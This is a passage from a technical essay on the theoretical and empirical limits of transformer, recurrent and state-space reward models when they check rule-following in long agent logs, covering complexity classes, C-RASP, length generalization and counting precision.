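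These constructions all rely on precision that grows with the length. Real networks compute with a fixed number of bits, and the theoretical results depend on how that limit is modelled. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) describe the two extremes in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*. In one model with finite precision, transformers recognise only languages whose automaton never returns to a state it has left. The order rule meets that condition. The toggle rule doesn't, and neither does the latest-word rule, because permission can be granted and withdrawn repeatedly. In another model with fixed precision, transformers can count.

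The size of a rule's automaton is a poor guide to whether a transformer can express the rule. A two-layer transformer can apply the tally rule, although no finite automaton can. The swap rule is harder for a transformer, even though its automaton has only 120 states.

### Why the swap rule is harder

The result of a list of swaps depends on their order, so the network can't just count how often each swap occurs. Looking up the latest swap isn't enough either, because its effect depends on where all the earlier ones left the reports.

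The relevant class, NC1, contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve when each gate has a limited number of inputs and the depth grows in proportion to log n. It includes all of TC0 and the recognition of every regular language. One problem in NC1 is to decide whether a list of rearrangements of five or more items returns every item to its original place. Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem is complete for NC1, meaning that every other problem in NC1 translates into it by a simple procedure. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) state the theorem in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could solve this problem at every length, NC1 would equal TC0. The swap rule is the same problem with only swaps in the list. It is no easier, because at most four swaps produce any rearrangement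 of five items.

The proof uses a list of swaps to imitate a logic gate. The log that breaks the swap rule is "swap 1–2, swap 2–3, swap 1–2, swap 2–3". Suppose the 1–2 swaps happen only if condition X holds, and the 2–3 swaps only if condition Y holds. If only one condition holds, the two remaining swaps are identical and cancel each other, and if neither holds, no swaps happen. The reports end up out of place only if both X and Y hold, so the log computes "X and Y".

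Larger formulas require nesting, with one such list in place of each step of another. With four items, the nesting soon stops working. The list above rotates three reports, but the same pattern applied to rotations of three yields at most a pair of separate swaps. Applied to such pairs, it leaves every item in place, because the order of the pairs makes no difference. With five items, two suitable rotations of all five combine into another rotation of all five, so the gates can nest to any depth. Each level multiplies the length of the list by four, so the length stays polynomial in n when the depth is proportional to log n. Mathematicians call a group of rearrangements solvable if repeating the pattern always ends with every item left in place, as it does for four items. Yang and colleagues cite the general result that constant-depth transformers can express every solvable regular language,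 which covers the order, latest-word and toggle rules.

A reward model has to rank logs, which is no easier here than the task in Barrington's theorem, accepting or rejecting a list. From any log, we can make 120 copies, each with a different ending of up to four swaps, padded with "read" events to the same length, so that the endings cover all 120 rearrangements. Exactly one copy leaves every report in its original slot, and a correct reward model would give that copy the highest score. If the highest-scoring copy is the one without extra swaps, the original log obeyed the rule. A constant-depth circuit can run the reward model on all 120 copies in parallel and compare the scores. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, every scalar reward model with a fixed number of layers will rank some pair of logs wrongly at some length. The same limit applies to a generative judge that answers immediately after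 reading the log, but not to one that writes out its reasoning first, because everything it writes becomes new input.

Nobody has proved that TC0 and NC1 differ, although most theorists expect that they do. Yang and colleagues call the question a 40-year-old open problem. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that researchers have no explicit lower bound against threshold circuits deeper than a small constant. In November 2026, AI systems proved a separation called VP ≠ VNP, which concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), that proof doesn't provide a technique for separating traditional complexity classes. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested in 2022 that experiments could provide a hint. If a transformer learned a task like the swap rule and made no errors on instances harder than those it trained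 on, that would be some evidence that the classes are equal.

Even if the classes differ, the theorem doesn't establish the input length at which errors begin or how many there are. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a transformer may solve such problems easily when the input is short.

### A shortcut through the log

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) describes how a network can avoid following an automaton one event at a time. Each event is a function from the state before it to the state after it. A network can combine two neighbouring events into one function without knowing the state before the first. It can do this for all neighbouring pairs at once, then combine the pairs into fours, the fours into eights, and so on.

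The table applies the method to the two logs for the swap rule. Reports D and E stay where they are.

| Log | Effect of events 1 and 2 on A, B, C | Effect of events 3 and 4 on A, B, C | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| swap 1–2, swap 2–3, swap 2–3, swap 1–2 | B, C, A | C, A, B | A, B, C |
| swap 1–2, swap 2–3, swap 1–2, swap 2–3 | B, C, A | B, C, A | C, A, B |

The network computes the two middle columns at the same time, and one more round gives the last column. Combining two rearrangements takes little computation. The network can represent a rearrangement by 25 bits, one for each pair of slots (i, j), where a 1 means that the report in slot i moves to slot j. The combined rearrangement moves a report from slot i to slot k if, for some slot j, the first moves it from i to j and the second moves it from j to k. There are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations of i, j and k, and a layer can check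 all of them at once.

Each round doubles the number of events that a combined function covers. The office agent's 440 events need 9 rounds, and 10,000 events need 14, since the base-2 logarithm of 10,000 is about 13.3. The method works for every finite automaton because any event can be written as a short table of states. A grant, for example, changes "closed" to "open" and leaves "open" and "broken" unchanged.

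The original construction needed a modified transformer and different weights for every input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal removed both restrictions in 2025. Their transformer repeats the same block of eight layers a number of times proportional to log n, then applies nine final layers. With one fixed set of weights, it recognises a given regular language at any length. Widening the network instead of adding layers is far less efficient, because the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in n.

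The same paper calculates that an ordinary transformer with a fixed depth of 32 layers can recognise regular languages on strings of up to 107 symbols, and one with 80 layers can do so on strings of up to 440,000. These figures imply that each doubling of the length requires about four more layers, which gives the other rows of this table.

| Length of the history | Rounds of combination | Layers that suffice |
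|---|---|---|
| 107 | 7 | 32 |
| 440 | 9 | about 40 |
| 10,000 | 14 | about 58 |
| 440,000 | 19 | 80 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | about 85 |

By this calculation, the 43 layers of the smaller DeepSeek-V4 are enough for about 720 steps, and the 61 layers of the larger version are enough for about 16,000. Other constructions may need fewer layers than the table lists. The TC0 limit alone therefore rarely prevents a reward model with dozens of layers from applying any of the five rules to a log of practical length.

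A real log needs more layers, however, because the table counts symbols and an event in an agent's log may take up hundreds of tokens. If each of 440 events fills 200 tokens, the log has 88,000 tokens, and a network that treats every token as a step needs about 71 layers. Fewer would be enough if some early layers numbered the events, so that later layers could skip the text between them. Some layers are also needed to recognise that a sentence is a revocation. The calculation also assumes attention can pick out the right positions exactly. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that in the construction by Liu and colleagues, the weights that control attention must grow slightly faster than the length of the input.

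Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers to recognise hard regular languages, and the depth the transformers needed closely matched what the theory predicted. These networks were not reward models, but the experiments support the idea that depth matters for learning a rule as well as expressing it. A network that learns a shortcut on short logs may still fail on longer ones.

### Networks that carry a state forward

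A recurrent network such as an LSTM updates its state at each token based on its previous state, so it can follow an automaton step by step. But it trains slowly on long texts because it must finish each token before starting the next, whereas a transformer processes all the tokens of a training text at once. Merrill and Sabharwal call this conflict the parallelism tradeoff and speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

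State-space models, the family that includes Mamba, are recurrent networks designed for parallel training. Their update is linear:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + b_t$$

Here h is the hidden state, and the matrix A and the vector b may depend on the current token. Two linear updates in a row are equivalent to a single linear update, so the network can combine them in pairs, as in the shortcut above, and process a training text of n tokens in about log₂ n rounds.

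Most state-space models use a diagonal matrix for A, which multiplies each number in the state by its own factor without mixing them. This is enough to track the latest grant or revocation, using one number to store the permission. A grant multiplies that number by 0 and adds 1, a revocation multiplies it by 0, and every other event multiplies it by 1. But the result of a list of swaps depends on their order, and a product of factors can't reflect that order.

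Stacking a fixed number of diagonal layers doesn't solve this problem. The stack stays within TC0, because threshold circuits can multiply and add long lists of numbers in constant depth. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal made this argument in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024). *M²RNN* (2026) summarises the result as showing that neither transformers nor linear state-space models with diagonal or input-independent matrices can do five-item tracking. Both limits depend on TC0 and NC1 being different.

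Changing the matrix can lift the limit. In many of these models the factors lie between 0 and 1, so a stored number can shrink but not change sign. If the model may also use −1, the toggle rule needs only one number, which each press multiplies by −1. Researchers describe this change as allowing negative eigenvalues, an eigenvalue being the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it keeps. For the swap rule, the matrix must also mix the numbers in the state. The matrix that exchanges two slots is

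$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = I - 2\,v v^{\top}, \qquad v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

where I is the matrix that changes nothing. A group of models called DeltaNets already uses matrices of the form I − βvvᵀ, originally with β between 0 and 1. The eigenvalue for v is 1 − β, so raising the upper limit of β to 2 allows an eigenvalue of −1 and makes an exact swap possible. The hidden state can then hold the five reports, and each event can exchange two of them. A variant called DeltaProduct multiplies several such matrices for each token, so that a single token can cause a more complicated rearrangement.

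Mixing makes parallel training take more computation, because each round of combination multiplies pairs of matrices. For a state of 64 numbers, the product of two diagonal matrices takes 64 multiplications, and the ordinary product of two full matrices takes 262,144. Much recent work looks for matrices that mix the state but still take little computation to multiply. IBM researchers presented one such design, PD-SSM, in 2025. *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking* (2026) describes PD-SSM's matrix as the product of a diagonal matrix and a matrix with a single 1 in each column. The column for a state has its 1 in the row of the next state, as in an automaton's transition table. Multiplying two of these matrices gives another of the same form, so parallel training remains efficient.

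The IBM researchers tested PD-SSM on the odd-or-even problem and related tasks, using strings up to six times as long as those in training. According to IBM Research's *The quest to teach LLMs how to count*, it averaged 98.5 per cent, at least 15 percentage points more than the other state-space models, and only an LSTM did better. The researchers also combined it with transformer layers and gave this hybrid a version of the odd-or-even problem in words. The hybrid answered correctly up to 40 characters, which is very short compared with an agent's log, while other state-space models struggled beyond 15.

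*M²RNN* instead updates its hidden state, a matrix, nonlinearly at each token. Such updates generally don't combine into one compact update, so the network has to process a text in order, like an LSTM. The aim is to make nonlinear recurrence practical for large language models.

None of these designs can express the tally rule for histories of every length if the arithmetic has a fixed number of bits. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026) shows that state-space models with such arithmetic can recognise only regular languages, which are the languages that finite automata recognise. With unbounded precision, state-space models can count.

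A hidden state of fixed size also can't store every detail of a long log, whereas attention can retrieve one when needed. Hybrid models combine the two, and some intentions require both. Suppose a user protects one of five folders at the start, and the agent then swaps the folders' names many times. To judge a later deletion in "folder 3", a reward model has to track which original folder now has that name, then look up what the user said about it. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) calls this state-based recall. Under the standard assumptions, neither a pure transformer nor a pure network of a recent DeltaNet type can express it in full, but a hybrid of the two can. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that a simple hybrid solves a version of the task written as computer code, for any number of lines.

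The benefit depends on which kind of recurrent layers the hybrid uses. A fixed stack of transformer layers and diagonal state-space layers can still compute only functions in TC0. IBM Research acknowledges that the hybrid design behind its Granite language models lacked a general ability to track state. Nemotron 3.5 Super would have the same limitation if its Mamba layers use the usual diagonal matrices.

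Published reward models with a recurrent base exist for simulated control tasks, such as the LSTM that Kim and colleagues tested. For language, a developer can turn a hybrid model into a scalar reward model in the usual way and keep its recurrent layers. A hybrid policy such as Nemotron 3.5 Super doesn't show that its reward model was also a hybrid, since developers can train a hybrid policy with a judge of any architecture. The IBM tests measured how well sequence models track state but didn't measure how well they rank agents' logs, so any advantage for a reward model is an inference from the shared layers.

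## Which rules hold in histories longer than those trained on

A transformer can express the latest-word rule at every length, but a trained one may apply it correctly only at the lengths in its training data. Suppose a layer averages over the log, counting a grant as +1, a revocation as −1 and everything else as 0, and the sign of the average decides whether a deletion is allowed. The latest permission message must outweigh all the earlier ones together, so the attention weights have to at least double from each position to the next. This doubling also gives more weight to unrelated events that come after the message. Attention computes each weight from the exponential of a score, so a permission message needs a higher score than other events to offset their weight. If 20 events separate the message from the deletion, a score lead of about 15 is enough to match their combined weight. For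 the office agent's gap of 399 events, the lead has to be about 277. Training on logs with gaps of at most 20 events doesn't require the network to learn such a lead. Without it, the average is too close to zero for the network's arithmetic to preserve its sign.

The tally rule needs no such adjustment, because every event gets equal weight at every length.

### Programs that only count

C-RASP is a small programming language that separates these two cases. Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced it in 2024 as a variant of RASP, a language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Each line of a program computes a value at every position i of the log, either a yes or no or a whole number. A line can check which event is at position i, combine earlier yes-or-no values, count the positions up to i where an earlier line is true, add or subtract counts, or compare them. The answer is the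 value of the last line at the last position. This program applies the tally rule:

```
approvals(i)  = number of positions j ≤ i with an approval
deletions(i)  = number of positions j ≤ i with a deletion
overdrawn(i)  = deletions(i) > approvals(i)
violations(i) = number of positions j ≤ i where overdrawn(j) is true
obeys(i)      = violations(i) ≤ 0
```

On the log that breaks the rule, the lines take these values:

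| | approve | delete | delete | approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approvals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| deletions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| overdrawn | no | no | yes | no |
| violations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| obeys | yes | yes | no | no |

The program has depth two because its fourth line counts the positions where a comparison of other counts is true. The order rule has a similar program, which flags each deletion where the number of backups so far is zero, then counts the flags. Neither program uses the length of the log, so the same lines work for 4 events or 4,000.

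Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that transformers selected by an idealised procedure generalize to longer inputs on every rule with a C-RASP program. For each maximum length n, the procedure takes the transformers that reproduce the rule perfectly on all inputs of up to n/2 events and picks one with the lowest, or nearly the lowest, complexity. Complexity is the sum of the number of layers and attention heads, the bits of precision, the size of the weights and a penalty for attention that depends on position alone. Once n exceeds some length N₀, every transformer picked this way is correct on all inputs of up to n events, twice the length it had to fit.

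The proof works by elimination. A C-RASP program translates into a single algorithm that works at every length, so the selected transformers never need to exceed a fixed complexity limit. Only finitely many algorithms are within that limit. Each wrong one makes a mistake on some input, and the procedure discards it once the training lengths include that input. After finitely many steps, only correct algorithms are left.

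Real training differs from this procedure. With five types of event, there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ logs of exactly 25 events, and no developer can train on all of them. Gradient descent also doesn't search for the least complex solution, although Huang and colleagues argue that ordinary initialisation has a similar effect to their penalty on positional attention. The theorem gives no value for N₀, and it covers transformers with learned vectors for absolute positions or with no position information, while many current language models encode positions by rotating vectors.

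For rules without a C-RASP program, the theorem implies failure only when the test length grows fast enough compared with the training length, so it doesn't predict failure at twice the training length. The evidence for earlier failure comes from an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 17 regular languages with strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. They had found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalized on the 13 and failed on the four.

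### A test for rules with finitely many states

Settling those 17 cases took a separate argument for each language. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang and colleagues, August 2026) replaced these arguments with a general test that applies to every rule a finite automaton can check.

The test is based on the effects of sequences of events. Two sequences have the same effect if, for each starting state of the automaton, both lead to the same state. The latest-word rule has only six effects. For example, "grant, revoke" has the same effect as "revoke", because both leave permission closed unless the rule was already broken. The effects, with the operation of applying one after another, form the rule's syntactic monoid.

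The theory uses two properties of effects. An effect is idempotent if doing it twice is the same as doing it once. Two effects belong to the same R-class if further events can turn each of them into the other. Yang and colleagues prove that every finite-state rule in C-RASP meets two conditions:

- Repeating any sequence of events eventually stops changing its effect. The technical term is aperiodic.
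- No R-class contains more than one idempotent.

The latest-word rule violates the second condition. Repeating "grant" or "revoke" changes nothing, so both are idempotent. "Grant, revoke" acts as "revoke", and "revoke, grant" acts as "grant", so each effect can turn into the other and both belong to one R-class. Because that class contains two idempotents, no C-RASP program computes the latest-word rule.

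The toggle rule violates the first condition. One press flips the setting, two restore it and three flip it again, so the effect of repeated presses never settles. The swap rule also violates it, because a log that repeats only "swap 1–2" behaves like a toggle.

| Rule | In C-RASP? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Order | yes | a program can count the backups before each deletion |
| Tally | yes | a program can compare approvals with deletions at each position |
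| Latest-word | no | "grant" and "revoke" are two idempotents in one R-class |
| Toggle | no | the effect of repeated presses never settles |
| Swap | no | the effect of repeating one swap never settles |

A transformer with a few layers can express four of these rules, all in TC0, but only two of the four are in C-RASP. The latest-word rule is among those that a transformer can express but is unlikely to apply correctly to logs longer than those it was trained on.

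The two conditions are necessary for a rule to be in C-RASP, but not sufficient. A finite-state rule is in C-RASP exactly when a cascade of bounded counters can track it. A bounded counter moves up or down by one and breaks if it leaves a fixed range, and each counter in the cascade reads the events together with the states of the counters before it. The procedure for deciding whether a cascade exists goes through the R-classes in order. In each class, it looks for a count that stays within bounds as long as the log stays in that class and that distinguishes effects earlier counts did not. If no such count exists and some effects are still not distinguished, the rule is not in C-RASP.

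A count that stays within bounds can't represent the latest-word rule, under which the most recent grant or revocation decides whether the permission is "open" or "closed". Suppose every grant adds a to the count and every revocation adds b. A user can repeat a grant any number of times without changing the permission, so the count stays within bounds only if a is zero. For the same reason, b must be zero. The count then never changes, so it can't distinguish "open" from "closed".

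The test's running time is polynomial in the number of effects, and an automaton with n states can have up to nⁿ effects. The test also detects differences that are hard to see by eye. For example, the rule that allows any sequence of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" is in C-RASP, but the rule for "ab" and "aabb" isn't.

### How the log is written

The latest-word rule is hard only because other steps can come between a permission and a deletion. If a log contained only grants, revocations and deletions, it would break the rule exactly when it began with a deletion or a deletion directly followed a revocation. A transformer could check that by looking at the previous event. If a log contained only presses, a transformer could check the toggle rule by looking at whether the last position number is even. Huang and colleagues extended C-RASP with information about neighbouring events and about regular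 patterns in position, such as odd and even. When other events can come in between, the extended language still can't express the latest-word rule or the toggle rule.

Changing what the log records can make a rule checkable by a counting program. Suppose the software records a permission message only when the message changes the permission, so that grants and revocations alternate. Permission is then open exactly when there has been one more grant than revocations, and a counting program can check this at each deletion. For the toggle rule, the software could record "switched on" and "switched off" instead of "pressed". The setting ends as it began if the two counts are equal. For the swap rule, the software could record which report leaves and which enters each slot. In all three cases, the software tracks the state and the network only has to compare counts. Users who write their own messages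 won't follow such a scheme, because people repeat themselves ("stop deleting", then "I said stop"), and each repetition makes the count wrong.

### An experiment on 125 languages

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers on 125 regular languages. For each language, they generated 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols and held back a fifth of them. They trained each network to output the state of the language's automaton after every symbol. Most networks had one, two or four layers, but the researchers tried up to twelve when the smaller ones failed on strings of the training lengths. They then tested the networks on strings of up to 500 symbols, using 1,000 strings for each 50-symbol range of lengths.

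Networks trained on languages in C-RASP kept nearly perfect accuracy far beyond the training length. On the other languages, accuracy fell rapidly, in most cases soon after 50 symbols. The researchers found the same division when they used more data, with 100,000 strings for each of 100 of the languages, and when they tested 50 more complicated languages with strings of up to 200 symbols.

The reported curves come from selected runs. For each language, the researchers chose the network size and learning rate that did best on the longest test strings. They then tried up to 1,000 random starting points until five runs were perfect at the training lengths, and plotted the best of the five. This selection makes the failures more convincing, since even the best run failed. The successes show only that training can find a general solution, not that it usually does. The averages over the five runs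 had the same pattern, but those runs had also been selected for being perfect at the training lengths.

The networks also had no position information, and a separator after each symbol kept them from reading the last symbol directly. Real reward models have position information and can see the last event directly. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that these differences help with local patterns but not with the latest-word or toggle rule.

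A bigger difference from reward modelling is that these networks received a correct answer after every symbol, while a scalar reward model usually learns from one comparison between two whole logs. In a 2025 study that Yang and colleagues discuss, Li and Cotterell trained transformers to accept or reject whole strings, which is closer to what a reward model does. Their transformers generalized only on languages whose automaton never returns to a state it has left, a condition that many C-RASP languages don't meet. Li and Cotterell tested only three languages of this disputed kind, so it is unclear whether the two studies' results differ because of the feedback or the choice of languages.

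### One remembered bit

Researchers noticed the weakness behind the latest-word rule before they had a theory of it. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained networks on strings made from three kinds of instruction, each followed by a bit. "Write" stores its bit, "ignore" does nothing, and after "read" the network must produce the bit from the latest "write". If writing 1 is a grant and writing 0 a revocation, producing the correct bit after "read" is the same task as deciding whether the latest-word rule permits a deletion.

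Training and test strings all had 256 instructions, so this experiment varied the gaps but not the length. In the training data, 10 per cent of the instructions were writes, so the chance that 100 instructions in a row contained no write was about 1 in 38,000. In one set of test strings, only 1 per cent were writes, which raised that chance to 37 per cent. Transformers that looked perfect on ordinary strings made occasional errors on these. They also made errors on strings with unusually many writes and reads, where the gaps were short, so distance was not the only cause. A single-layer LSTM made no errors in any of 100 runs, although it was trained on a twentieth as many samples.

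Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers with different sizes, position encodings and forms of regularisation. Some changes reduced the error rate by a factor of ten or more, but none removed the errors reliably. One change made attention concentrate on fewer positions, but sometimes on the wrong write. Adding the rare kinds of string to the training data worked best by a wide margin, though only 6 of 25 such runs had no detected errors.

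This suggests that reward models should benefit more from comparisons in which hundreds of unrelated events separate a revocation from a deletion than from additional comparisons of the usual kind. But the networks improved on the types of string that the researchers added, so they may not have learned a rule that holds for gaps of every length.

### Learning one length at a time

The contrast with the LSTM also appears in how much data a network needs. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest number of training sequences from which a network learns to track a state. The test sequences had the same lengths as the training sequences, so a network that failed had not learned the task even at the lengths it was trained on. One task was to decide whether the number of 1s in a sequence is odd, which is the toggle rule with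 1 as a press and 0 as any other event. The table shows the results when the network received only the final answer for each sequence, the setting closest to a scalar reward model's. Sequence lengths ranged from 2 to the maximum shown.

| Network | Up to 5 events | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, six layers | 37 | 549 | not learned | not learned |
| LSTM, one layer | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
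| State-space model with full matrices, one layer | 6 | 27 | 38 | 70 |

A training-set size counted as sufficient if at least one of 15 runs succeeded. When the transformer received the correct state after every event, it learned the task for all four length ranges, but it needed about 11,700 sequences for lengths up to 30. With the same information, the LSTM needed at most four sequences for any of the ranges.

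To find out why, the researchers compared learning all lengths together with learning each length separately. If N_n is the number of sequences needed for length n alone, and N_joint is the number needed for all lengths from 2 to L at once, the sharing factor is

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}}$$

A factor well above 1 means that training on examples of one length also helps with other lengths. On addition modulo 5, the transformer's factor was around 1 or below with every kind of feedback. When the transformer wrote out the intermediate sums, its factor was 0.28, so training a separate network for each length would have taken less data. The two recurrent networks had factors well above 1, except when they wrote out the intermediate sums after reading the whole input. Mamba did slightly better than the transformer in most formats but far worse than the two recurrent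 networks.

Networks with a high sharing factor also tended to work on longer sequences than those in training. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that transformers learn a largely separate solution for each length, while recurrent networks learn one step and repeat it. This would mean that training a transformer reward model on thousands of comparisons between logs of 20 events does little to determine how it will score logs of 40.

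That inference doesn't extend to all five rules. Every task in the study, including one that rearranges five items, is a toggle or swap task and therefore outside C-RASP. The study didn't test whether transformers share what they learn across lengths on the order or tally rule. All the networks were also small and started from random weights.

### How long the training logs must be

For rules in C-RASP, a developer would want to know the length N₀ at which the guarantee of Huang and colleagues begins. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first bounds, for idealised transformers with one or two layers. Their argument is that a short log can stand in for a long one. If a layer only averages over events, a log of 4,000 events with 30 per cent approvals affects it in the same way as a log of 400 with the same proportion. Two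 networks that agree on all short logs must then nearly agree on the long ones. For one layer, the sufficient length is at most proportional to the larger of

$$2^{p/\gamma} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{L^2 \Delta^7 |\Sigma|^6 \tau^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ is the smallest difference between attention scores, L measures the size of the weights and |Σ| is the number of event types. The position vectors repeat after Δ positions, the network treats the last τ positions specially, and ε is the permitted error. Doubling the number of event types multiplies the second expression by 64. These expressions are upper limits, so much shorter logs may be enough, but it is plausible that a network needs longer logs when there are more event types or its weights are larger.

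No such formula can cover all of C-RASP. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the size of a program, even for programs of depth two. For any polynomial equation in whole numbers, one can build a C-RASP program that accepts some log exactly when the equation has a solution. The number of times each symbol occurs in the log is the value of one variable. If a computable bound existed, one could run this program on every log up to that length and compare it with a program that rejects everything. If the two agreed on all these logs, they would agree on every log, and the equation would have no solution. This procedure would decide whether any such equation has a solution, which mathematicians have known since 1970 to be impossible.

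The theorem concerns the worst case among all programs of a given size, so the tally rule itself may not need long training logs, even though its program has depth two. The same paper proves a computable bound on the necessary length for transformers whose precision is fixed throughout, including inside attention. For these transformers, the length can grow exponentially with the size of the program, but no faster. Of the five example rules, they can represent only the order rule.

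For this restricted kind of transformer, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, worked out how the length of the examples trades off against their number. Their theory starts from an automaton that compares the learned rule with the true one and never returns to a state it has left. Let C be a limit on how many steps forward this automaton can take. If training logs are shorter than C events, some disagreements may never show up, and no number of examples gives a guarantee. Above C, the bound on the error is proportional to

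$$\frac{1}{N \cdot a(K)}, \qquad a(K) = P\big(\text{at least } C \text{ successes in } K \text{ trials with chance } 1/s\big)$$

where N is the number of logs, K is their maximum length and s is the number of event types. The events in the logs are random, and each one has at least a chance of 1/s of moving the automaton forward.

With five event types and C = 10, a is about 1 in 10 million for logs of 10 events, 0.56 for 50 events and 0.998 for 100 events. Going from 10 to 50 events therefore reduces the number of logs that the bound requires by a factor of about five million, while going from 50 to 100 reduces it by less than half. Henry and colleagues also found in experiments that a few long strings can be more useful than many short ones with the same total number of tokens. The bound doesn't account for the extra time raters take to judge a long log. Even so, a developer who can label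 only a fixed amount of text has a reason to include some long logs, at least for rules like the order rule.

### Whether pretraining changes the outcome

Reward models for language start from pretrained models, and pretraining might supply general methods that a small network can't find on its own. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra et al., 2025) tested this with string-lookup tasks. Given a symbol that occurs several times in a string, the network must return the symbol that followed its first occurrence in one task, and its last occurrence in another. The first-occurrence task can be expressed in C-RASP with position information, but the last-occurrence task can't, because it is a version of the flip-flop problem.

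The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters on strings of up to 100 symbols and tested it on strings of 101 to 200. It remained perfect on every task in C-RASP, including the first-occurrence task, but made errors on the last-occurrence task and the others outside C-RASP. The researchers also tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of up to 70 billion parameters, without fine-tuning, by giving them examples in the prompt. The theory predicted these models' results poorly. They were bad at finding the first occurrence, which is in C-RASP, and nearly perfect at copying strings of up to 50 symbols with repetitions, which isn't.

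In longer texts, which were meaningless paragraphs of about 500 tokens, the model made copying errors almost only at tokens that were followed by different tokens in different places. To continue correctly from such a token, the model must know which occurrence it has reached. A reward model faces a related problem if it has to check that an agent left a folder as it found it by comparing a long list of files with an earlier list.

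These experiments weaken but don't remove the objection that the theory applies only to small networks trained from scratch. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned only one model, which was already old in 2025. They also counted any accuracy below 100 per cent as a failure, but a reward model that misjudges one long log in a thousand may still be useful. Veitsman and colleagues point out that a model trained on very long contexts might seldom be given a history longer than those it was trained on. DeepSeek-V4, for example, was trained on sequences of up to a million tokens.

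However, pretraining on long texts doesn't necessarily make a reward model reliable on long logs. GPT-2 was pretrained on texts of up to 1,024 tokens, far longer than the 200 symbols in the test, but the fine-tuned model still failed just beyond the 100 symbols on which it had learned the task. A reward model likewise learns from the comparisons in its training data how a revocation should affect its score. If those comparisons contain only short logs, long pretraining texts may help little. This is an inference, because the networks in these experiments all predicted symbols or states rather than scoring an agent's log.

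## Counting events in a history

Instructions that involve numbers can require a reward model to count in different ways. "Send at most three emails" sets a small threshold. The tally rule compares two running totals, approvals and deletions, whatever their size. If the agent ends its work with "I deleted 212 files" but the log contains 214 deletions, the reward model should mark the summary down, which requires an exact count. C-RASP has programs for thresholds and comparisons, but they don't show how large a count a real network can handle.

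### What averaging does to a count

Suppose a log has 1,000 events, and an attention layer gives each event the same weight, with a value of 1 for an email and 0 for anything else. Changing one of the other events to an email raises the output by 0.001, or by 1/n in a log of n events. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that such averages measure only proportions, so the network needs some information about length or position to turn them into counts.

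Many language models store their vectors in a format called bfloat16, which keeps eight significant binary digits. Rounding to that format has the following effect in a log of 1,000 events:

| What the layer averages | Log that obeys the rule | Log that breaks it | Still different after rounding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, with a limit of 3 | 3 emails: 0.003 | 4 emails: 0.004 | yes |
| Emails, with a limit of 300 | 300 emails: 0.300 | 301 emails: 0.301 | no, both become 0.3008 |
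| Approvals (+1) and deletions (−1) | 300 of each: 0 | 300 approvals, 301 deletions: −0.001 | yes |

Whatever the length of the log, the relative difference between neighbouring counts shrinks as the counts grow. Four emails are a third more than three, but 301 are only 0.3 per cent more than 300. With eight binary digits of precision, neighbouring counts are certain to have different stored values only up to about 128. This limit is not fixed, because a network can store more digits by spreading a count over several numbers in a vector. Comparing the number of approvals with the number of deletions avoids the problem because they cancel in the average.

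The cancellation works only if attention gives both kinds of event equal weight. If approvals get 1 per cent more weight than deletions, 300 approvals count as 303, and up to three excess deletions no longer make the average negative. With 30 approvals and the same imbalance, a single excess deletion still makes the average negative, so the error might never appear in training if the logs are short.

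Yang and colleagues proved a computable length bound for transformers with fixed precision throughout, but these transformers can express only rules built from statements of the form "this happened earlier". Such rules can enforce a small threshold. For a limit of three emails, one layer marks every email that has an earlier email, the next marks every email that has an earlier marked one, and a third then marks the fourth email and any later ones. Raising the limit by one takes another layer, so this method suits a limit of 3 but not a limit of 300. To compare tallies, a transformer needs a number of bits inside attention that grows with the logarithm of the input length, though the rest of the network can keep a fixed number. The attention layer's output vector must also carry any exact count. A log of 440 events allows 441 different counts, so that vector must hold at least nine bits of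 information about the count.

### Many kinds of event in one vector

Yehudai and colleagues studied a simple task, counting exactly how many times the last token of a sequence occurs in it. The difficulty depends on the number of distinct tokens and the number of entries in each vector. If a vector has at least as many entries as there are distinct tokens, each token can have its own entry, and one averaging layer records the fraction of the sequence that each token makes up.

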